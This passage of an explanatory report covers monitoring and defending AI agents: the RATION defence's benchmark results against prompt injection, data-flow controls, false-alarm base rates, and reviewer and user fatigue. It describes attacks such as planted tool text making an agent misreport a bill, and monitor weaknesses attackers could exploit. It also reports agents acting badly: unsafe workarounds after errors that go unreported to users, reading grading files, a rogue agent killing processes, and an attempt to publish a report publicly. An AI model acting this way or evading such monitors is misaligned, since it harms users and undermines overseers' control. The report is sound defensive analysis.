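| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are large reductions in attack success, with little lost work. The defenses do use some extra computing. On DTap's telecom tasks, RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent.

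Results on DTap varied widely around the average. Attack success fell from 40.6 to 4.0 per cent in customer service, but only from 48.5 to 39.4 per cent in medicine. One possible reason is that an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis may not need the agent to make any unusual calls. In one telecom attack, text planted in a tool's description led the agent to look up a bill of $75.89 and tell the user it was $80. Counting calls would not have detected this attack, because the agent made the correct tool call and only misreported the result.

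RATION's benefit also depends on the model. The AgentDyn and AgentDojo results are for GPT-4.1, because nearly all of those attacks failed against the newer GPT-5.4 even without a defence. RATION would therefore have added almost no protection for GPT-5.4 on those two benchmarks. The DTap results are for GPT-5.4, which makes them more relevant to current agents. RATION also reduced attack success in most kinds of DTap work with four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

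Attacks that the researchers optimised against RATION succeeded in up to 15.7 per cent of telecom runs, compared with 6.4 per cent for the standard attacks. Du and colleagues, who work at the AI company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, were testing their own design. They have released the code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

### What the activity thresholds added

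RATION's main results are for all its controls together, and most of those controls have little to do with velocity. Du and colleagues switched the controls on one at a time to measure each one's effect.

| Controls switched on | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn | Utility under attack, AgentDyn | Benign utility, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
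| User's constraints on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| Plus list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Plus activity thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% |

On AgentDyn, attack success fell by 52.3 percentage points. The user's own constraints account for 44.6 of those points, or about 85 per cent, and the activity thresholds account for 4.5. On the telecom tasks, the thresholds made no difference to attack success.

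Some of the user's constraints are also counts, such as "send at most two messages". Adding these limits on totals cut attack success on AgentDyn from 22.4 to 9.1 per cent, a much bigger drop than the thresholds based on past runs achieved. A limit seems most useful when the user specifies the number. But many requests don't include a number, and an organisation that monitors agents from their logs may never see the request.

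The comparison puts the activity thresholds at a slight disadvantage because they came last, when the other controls had already stopped most of the attacks. On their own, they might have stopped many of the same ones. An organisation with only a velocity flag would most want to know how the thresholds perform alone, but Du and colleagues didn't publish that test.

The thresholds may also have prevented some useful work. Benign utility on AgentDyn fell from 70.0 to 63.3 per cent when the researchers added them, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way. That margin implies a sample of about 60 harmless tasks, so the fall is roughly four tasks.

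Other results suggest that the loss of utility was real, at least on these tasks. Utility under attack fell by 6.3 points, with a margin of error of only about four points. In five repeated runs, benign utility averaged 61.7 per cent with the whole of RATION and 69.3 per cent with no defence, a gap several times the usual variation between runs. But the repeated runs used the same 60 tasks and didn't isolate the thresholds, so they can't show how much the thresholds alone would reduce utility on other tasks. On the telecom tasks, both kinds of utility rose slightly when the researchers added the thresholds.

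### Why the exact threshold mattered so little

Raising the thresholds did not consistently let more attacks through, although choosing a threshold is supposed to be a trade-off between catching attacks and interrupting legitimate work. When Du and colleagues raised them from the 80th percentile of past runs to the 95th and then to the maximum, attack success on AgentDyn went from 1.1 to 1.4 to 1.0 per cent. On the telecom tasks, it fell from 6.8 to 6.4 per cent and stayed there.

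This is partly because the other controls had left few attacks for the thresholds to stop. Exceeding a threshold also only triggers a reminder for the agent to reconsider, so moving the threshold changes when that reminder comes. Attacked runs tended to use more calls and tokens than harmless runs of the same request, with the biggest differences among the most active runs, so some attacks would have exceeded any of the three settings.

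Another reason is that RATION's 95th percentile is the same as the maximum when there are fewer than 20 past runs. AgentDyn appears to have 20 harmless tasks in each of its three areas. The researchers set the thresholds for each fifth of the tasks using only the other four-fifths, which would leave 16 tasks per area, divided among four or five categories. If they ran each task once, no category could have had 20 past runs, so the two settings would have been identical throughout and the small differences between their results on AgentDyn would be due to chance.

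With only four past runs in a category, even the 80th percentile is the maximum, so the test offers little guidance on setting a threshold from months of logs. Harmless runs may also have exceeded the thresholds quite often, because if past and new runs are similar, a new one has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the highest of four. This would hardly reduce benign utility, since an agent that receives a reminder can repeat the call and finish the task. But a flag that alerted a person at the same threshold would have caused a false alarm each time a harmless run exceeded it.

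More detailed categories didn't help much either. With a single set of thresholds and usual tools for each area of work, 2.1 per cent of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded, compared with 1.4 per cent with separate categories. This is mildly encouraging for a company whose logs don't record what kind of task an agent was doing.

A company with a new agent has no past runs from which to set limits. Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent realistic requests, ran the agent on them and set the limits from the results. Attack success changed by less than one point on every benchmark, but benign utility fell from 63.3 to 53.3 per cent on AgentDyn and from 80.0 to 48.3 per cent on ASB. The invented tasks also determined the list of permitted tools, so the loss may have come from missing tools rather than from thresholds that were too low. Either way, limits based on invented tasks seem risky for an agent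 in real use.

### Errors without an attacker

An agent can also become too active without an attacker. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated errors such as a missing file, a web page that doesn't exist or a site that limits how often it can be accessed. In 64.9 per cent of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent took an unsafe action of medium or high severity while trying to get around the problem. In half of those cases, it didn't tell the user.

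In a trial run, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website. It tried variations of the address, searched until a search engine temporarily blocked it, and then read every text file in the researcher's GitHub repositories. One file contained an AI safety test with requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

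That run involved many actions that a velocity flag could count, but other unsafe responses involve very few. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In one harness, GPT-5 probed for other web pages or sites in 83 of 120 runs with a missing page, and contacted or tried to contact outsiders in 65. Unlike probing, which usually takes many requests, sending an unwanted email takes only one.

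Du and colleagues tested RATION on two of these scenarios using GPT-5.4. When a page was missing, RATION reduced the share of unsafe runs from 83.3 per cent to zero, while the best rival defence reduced it to 25 per cent. When a site limited requests, RATION reduced the share from 11.1 per cent to zero. With RATION, the agent also completed every task in which no error occurred.

Those percentages come from very few runs. RATION reduced unsafe runs from ten to none on the 12 tasks with a missing page, and from two to none on the 18 tasks with limited requests. If the true rate of unsafe runs with RATION were 20 per cent, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing none in 12 runs.

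Du and colleagues suggest that the thresholds helped by limiting how far the agent could escalate its search. That is plausible, but the list of usual tools was also in force, and they didn't test the two separately here. They measured task success only in runs without errors, so the results don't show whether RATION stopped reasonable attempts to recover, such as checking whether the page had moved.

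### Rules on where data may go

The same tests included CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted data. CaMeL blocks forbidden data flows instead of raising an alert about them. Its results indicate what strict information-flow tracking can achieve and how much work it can prevent. The tests did not include FIDES, which labels data with its permitted readers.

| Defence | What it restricts | AgentDojo: attack success / benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success / benign utility |
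|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 62.5% / 86.0% | 53.7% / 68.3% |
| CaMeL | Data flows | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | What the agent with tools learns from untrusted content | 0.7% / 51.4% | 0.3% / 13.3% |
| Progent | Tools and the details of each call | 7.1% / 80.9% | 2.2% / 6.7% |
| DRIFT | Tools and call details, adjusted during the task | 9.2% / 73.1% | 5.4% / 36.7% |
| RATION | User's constraints, tools and activity | 0.0% / 83.6% | 1.4% / 63.3% |

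CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks as it did without a defence. The loss was greatest on tasks in Slack, where the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 95.2 to 23.8 per cent. On AgentDyn the agent completed no harmless tasks, probably because they require it to change its plan in response to what it reads.

Twin Agent had similar problems. It keeps untrusted content away from the agent that can use tools and gives it only short hints. In one run with no attack and no error, the hints contained all the facts the agent needed, but the agent kept trying to check them against the original web page and never finished.

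The AgentDojo results are the fairest measure of CaMeL, because Du and colleagues used the CaMeL developers' software there. On DTap, they used another team's version, which only approximates how CaMeL tracks data. Attacks against that version succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time, but this is probably weak evidence of how well CaMeL itself performs.

These results don't show the false-alarm rate of a sensitive-data flag. Some harmless tasks may have failed because CaMeL's way of planning didn't suit them, even if no data was about to go anywhere forbidden.

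### Other tests on agents' records

There are still few tests of anomaly detection on agents' logs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, a literature review from August 2026, found that none of the papers it covered directly addressed anomaly detection while an agent is running. The closest work monitored how agents used their tools. A few other 2026 papers address the problem, though most use more than simple counts.

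*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent in isolation and records the files, commands and network connections it uses, instead of relying on the agent's own account. Its security analysis flagged four of five categories of attack without any false alerts. It also found that, of the runs that had passed all their tests, 18 per cent included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7 per cent the agent had read the files used to grade its work. A velocity flag would miss a single action like reading a grading file, but a sensitive-data flag could catch it.

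Another approach is to train a model to read the full record of the agent's run so far and judge whether the agent should continue. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) reports that such a guard cut attack success on AgentDojo, excluding attacks meant only to disrupt the service, from 20.82 to 0.40 per cent. This result isn't directly comparable with RATION's, because attack success without a defence was 62.5 per cent in the RATION test. The guard checks the record only after a tool has returned its result, so it can't undo a harmful call the agent has already made.

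*TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggled to distinguish abnormal trajectories from normal ones, while a model trained for the purpose did better. The researchers created the abnormal examples by altering correct trajectories, so the test doesn't show how well the trained model would recognise faults that arise on their own.

Some work is closer to velocity flags. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how varied an agent's recent tool calls are, to detect when it has stopped working coherently and started to loop. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give each part of a task a token budget based on harmless runs. Unlike RATION's thresholds, the budget doesn't grow when the agent tries again. Once it runs out, the agent can only draw on a small reserve shared across the whole task. Chen and colleagues report that this kept token use within bounds while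 preserving the agent's ability to do harmless tasks. But a budget doesn't necessarily stop an attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), caps on tokens and tool calls limited how much attacks could consume, but most attacks still succeeded by using as much of the allowance as they could.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records which tools an agent used in earlier runs and where the details of each call came from, then compares new calls with that record. A language model judges only the calls that this comparison leaves unclear. This could help with the support agent, since a reply containing details from the customer's own record would match thousands of earlier runs. But a reply containing details from someone else's record might look the same, unless the software also recorded whose data it was.

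The most direct test of volume baselines is still Canale's, though its simulated logs did not come from AI agents. The hourly baselines raised the share of all simulated attacks detected from 71 to 80 per cent. False alarms fell slightly, from 18.6 to 17.4 a day, because some alerts that had been false now included evidence of an attack. The baselines found 14 of 15 database exports but only 7 of 14 spikes in copying between systems.

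## How often are the flags wrong, and what do false alarms cost?

Suppose a company's agents carry out 18,000 runs a day, each run being one task from start to finish, and two of those runs are harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 1.8 true alerts (0.90 × 2) and about 180 false ones (0.01 × 17,998), so its precision is:

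1.8 / (1.8 + 180) = about 1 per cent

A detector with a lower false-alarm rate does better, but the rate has to be very low before most alerts are worth reading.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Catching more harmful runs would hardly change these figures. If the detector in the first row caught all of them, its precision would still be only 1.1 per cent.

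The figure of two harmful runs a day is an assumption, and few companies know their own figure. With 20 harmful runs a day, precision in the first row would be 9 per cent. At either rate, a run without an alert is almost certainly harmless, mostly because harm is rare. With two harmful runs a day, a detector that never fired would classify 8,999 of every 9,000 runs correctly.

### The base-rate problem

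*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem. Its example is a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, it would raise about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

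Axelsson then looked at published tests of real detectors. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour as velocity flags do, all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his scenario. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to what he required. The tests are more than 25 years old and did not involve AI agents, but the same arithmetic still applies.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless you know whether it is measured per run or per tool call. If each of the 18,000 daily runs contains 50 tool calls, a flag that wrongly fires on 0.1 per cent of runs causes 18 false alerts a day, while one that wrongly fires on 0.1 per cent of the 900,000 calls causes 900, though some may fall in the same run. A vendor could describe either flag as 99.9 per cent accurate on harmless activity.

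A simple velocity flag has the same problem. If the support agent's hourly record counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of 70 records wrongly flags one hour in 740. A company with 100 such agents working around the clock would then get about three false alerts a day, or 97 a month. If one real theft occurred that month and the flag caught it, precision would again be about 1 per cent.

### Snowflake's two counts

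The data company Snowflake published two accounts of its agent monitoring in October 2026. The first describes a review of 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore at least 3.4 per cent, and would be 8 per cent if every unresolved case proved real. Most of the flagged work, including defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, only resembled an attack. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were attempts that other controls had blocked, so not all of them caused damage.

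Snowflake says these figures don't measure the detector's accuracy in production. The review covered only the 610 sessions the detector selected, so it can't show how much harm the detector missed. Snowflake also doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined to find those 610.

The other account, also by Snowflake, reports a trial on about 12,000 agent runs by engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One flag caught a rogue agent that had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people had been doing ordinary software development that looked like network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network). One correct flag in three is much better than 21 in 610, but three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

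Snowflake says the detector flags fewer than 0.2 per cent of about 18,000 runs a day, or at most 36. That total includes both correct flags and false alarms. If two runs a day were harmful and the detector caught 90 per cent of them, 5 per cent of 36 flags would be correct. Snowflake hasn't published how many of the detector's flags its reviewers confirmed.

The company is reporting on a product it plans to sell. Its detector is also much more sophisticated than a velocity or sensitive-data flag, because it uses language models to read whole trajectories, including the user's request. A simple count uses less information, so its precision would probably be lower for the same kinds of harm.

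Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for simple flags on agents in real use. The closest is an incidental result from a security test in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), where one monitor had a fixed rule that fired at 60 or more requests a minute. The researchers' testing software sent about 250 samples a second, which triggered the rule and gave the monitor a high false-positive count.

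### Error rates for coding agents

Better figures exist for classifiers that decide whether a coding agent may take an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for one that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its fast first stage is biased towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated exfiltration missed |
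|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees. The middle column is based on only 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Other tests of the same product gave very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that were deliberately vague about how much the agent was allowed to touch. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises the paper, auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of safe ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets certain kinds through unchecked, but the classifier still missed 70.3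 per cent of the dangerous actions it did check.

In that test, 27 of the 49 blocks were correct, a precision of 55 per cent. Precision was that high only because 142 of the 253 actions were dangerous. It would be much lower on an ordinary working day, when few actions are dangerous. At the same error rates, 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, would lead to about two correct blocks and nearly 2,000 false ones.

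### Reviewers' hours

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, the detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of runs creates about 30 hours of work a day, enough for nearly four full-time reviewers. The reviewers would spend about 17 hours for each harmful run they found. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the work falls to 3.3 hours a day.

At ten minutes each, the 561 authorised sessions would have taken about 94 hours to review. Ten minutes is a guess and may be too low, since Snowflake's reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

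A flag with low precision can still be worth its cost. At $60 an hour, 17 hours of review for each harmful run costs about $1,000. That is worth paying if the run would have exposed thousands of customers' records, but not if it was a loop that wasted 50 cents of tokens. A company could reasonably accept many more false alarms from a flag on bulk copying than from one on runaway loops.

The harder problem is keeping reviewers attentive. Axelsson concluded that most operators would have completely lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because he could find no such experiments in computer security. When a detector has a precision of 1 per cent, 99 per cent of its alarms are false.

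Attackers can exploit frequent false alarms. Axelsson recalls old security advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false ones. Someone copying records through an agent might choose month-end for the same reason.

Responding to every flag is costly, and ignoring them all makes them useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes this point about older intrusion detectors and proposes policies based on waiting time instead. Waiting for more evidence would work much better against slow theft than against fast copying.

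### Interrupted work

A false alarm is more disruptive when the software blocks the action instead of just notifying someone. Suppose a classifier checks 200 harmless actions in a coding task and has a 0.4 per cent chance of blocking each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 55 per cent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). With the classifier's first stage alone, there would be about 17 false blocks.

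Anthropic limits the disruption from false blocks by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. In that case, the agent only has to retry once. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software alerts a person to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the task.

An agent that works around a block can create new risks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, which is often useful but can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action's whole purpose. In one incident in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. The upload failed because of an ordinary error, but a false block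 could presumably prompt the same kind of workaround.

Published figures make it hard to tell how much legitimate work such controls interrupt. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal. It takes this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from false ones. In controlled tests of RATION, the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by about eight percentage points on one benchmark, though this was the combined effect of all its controls.

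### What developers give up

These controls also burden companies when they build an agent. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on risks in agents for users. The developers' controls included human approval, tool restrictions, time limits and sensitive-data filters, so their answers cover more than flags.

| Concern | Developers who raised it |
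|---|---|
| More engineering work | 22 of 35 |
| Controls that behave inconsistently | 17 of 35 |
| Worse performance by the agent | 12 of 35 |
| Competition with business priorities | 10 of 35 |
| Lack of time | 9 of 35 |
| Extra running costs | 6 of 35 |

One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another, whose agent served bank customers, pointed out that a customer may legitimately need to see a transaction ID that a filter would hide. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers often make agents safer by making them less able to choose their own actions and adapt to circumstances.

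The inconsistency arises partly because many of the controls use language models. If a developer adds a second model to check the first, the second can fail too. A plain count is consistent, since the same log always gives the same number, but it doesn't show whether the work was legitimate.

The interviews cover only what developers at one company remembered or chose to mention. These developers all had experience dealing with risks, so developers elsewhere may worry less about controls simply because they use fewer.

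### People who approve without reading

Some flags go to the user instead of a security reviewer. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding exercise in which it had replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

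The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and might have been more careful with their own. Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to welcome evidence that people perform poorly. Still, the drop over the session is what one would expect if repeated prompts make people less careful. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read at least some of the questions.

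An independent study, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found people more alert but still far from reliable. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of these overreaching actions.

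Base rates may also partly explain the contrast with the 13.6 per cent. More than a third of the prompts in Yan's study deserved a refusal, while the testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. The people and the actions differed too, and phoning an airport without being asked is much less alarming than a destructive command.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In 114 of 140 cases they had set the rule to "ask", which left the decision for later. The comparison isn't clean, because this group saw prompts only where their rules called for them, but it suggests that people won't necessarily review alerts more carefully when there are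 fewer of them.

### Limits loosened until they catch little

People who are tired of prompts can also switch them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

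*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts users face in a session, many of which show a command without explaining its effect on their files.

Those 80 cases are 28 per cent of the reports, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products and periods, but the reports don't show that automatic approval makes harm more likely. Many users had, however, given up a check that might have helped.

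There is no similar evidence on how often security teams raise the thresholds of velocity flags. They have a clear incentive to do so, because raising a threshold is the quickest way to shorten the queue of alerts, and nobody notices the thefts that no longer trigger one. A team that records each change and reruns old incidents against the new threshold would at least know which of those incidents it would now miss.

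### Watching staff more closely

Checking an alert about an agent often means reading an employee's work. Reviewers examined what people had asked their agents to do in the 561 sessions that Snowflake classed as authorised, although those people had done nothing wrong. Snowflake removes names and other identifying details before a model reads the record, but authorised reviewers can still see who was involved. Snowflake also stresses that a finding is not a conclusion about a person or their intent.

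An alert about a person can also trigger one about an agent. One detection in Microsoft's Entra service fires when an agent signs in on behalf of a user already flagged as risky. This makes sense if a thief is using the user's password, but if the alert about the user was false, the agent's alert will probably be false too.

Evidence on how employees respond to this monitoring seems to be lacking. They might avoid using agents for sensitive but legitimate work, or use unapproved tools that the company can't see. Reducing false alarms could worsen the privacy problem, because the extra context that helps a detector includes people's roles, permissions and instructions.

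### Agent baselines and authorised scope

Some false alarms occur because a company compares an agent's behavior with the wrong baseline. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a blog post for the security company Splunk, Sharad warns that judging an agent by human standards may produce a flood of false positives, while treating it as ordinary automation may hide real anomalies.

Suppose a company's human support staff read an average of eight records an hour, with a standard deviation of three. A threshold three standard deviations above that average would be 17, and an agent that averages 40 would exceed it nearly every hour. If the company instead gave the agent the same allowance as a backup script, perhaps 5,000 records an hour, a theft of 4,000 records in an hour would not trigger a flag. A baseline calculated from the agent's own work avoids both errors, but the company has to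 maintain one for each kind of agent and rebuild it after major updates.

Knowing what the agent was authorised to do can reduce false alarms even more. Snowflake tried its detector on about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's defences by attacking them. At first, the detector found potentially risky activity by every tester. Once it took account of the authorised scope of their testing, it issued no alerts.

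Having no alerts would be an excellent result if none of the testers had exceeded their authority. But a detector that ignored everything testers did would also issue no alerts, and Snowflake doesn't report adding real misuse to the sessions to see whether the detector would catch it. OpenAI's staff had similar context when they let the ExploitGym test continue, two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

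Classifiers also make many of their mistakes when assessing authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A written scope that names the permitted systems, actions and dates would leave less to interpretation, but someone has to write it and keep it current.

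### A second look, at a price

Screening in two stages reduces the number of alerts that need expensive review. Snowflake screens every run with a cheap model and sends only the suspicious ones to a more capable model, which also gets extra context. A company could use a velocity or sensitive-data flag as the first stage and have a model or a person read the trajectory only when the flag fires.

Anthropic's error rates give an idea of what this gains and loses. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones:

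- **First stage alone:** it blocks 850 harmless actions and about nine dangerous ones, a precision of 1 per cent.
- **Both stages:** they block 40 harmless actions and about eight dangerous ones, a precision of 17 per cent.

Missing one more dangerous action to avoid 810 false blocks seems worthwhile for most work. It might not be worthwhile for an agent that can delete a live database, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

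The second stage can't recover anything the first one missed, so if the company uses a flag as its first stage, it should set the threshold low and accept that most of what the flag passes on will be harmless. Even with a low threshold, a velocity flag would miss a single copied ticket, as in the ServiceNow demonstration.

### False positives and harmless true alerts

Many of the alerts that reviewers close correctly detected unusual activity that turned out to be harmless. For example, a flag for sign-in spikes detects a real spike when a month-end job makes the support agent sign in far more often than usual. If a logging fault counted each sign-in twice, the resulting alert would be a different kind of error, because there was no spike.

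Microsoft gives administrators separate responses for false positives and what it calls benign true positives. "Confirm safe" is for false positives and stops similar alerts. "Dismiss risk" can be used for benign true positives, when the administrator wants similar activity to keep raising alerts. Both kinds of alert count against precision, but only false positives are a reason to change the detector.

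A busy reviewer may prefer whichever button stops the alerts. Confirming the month-end job as safe would stop them but could hide later misuse. If the reviewer dismisses the risk instead, the alert will come back every month, which takes two hours a year at ten minutes an alert.
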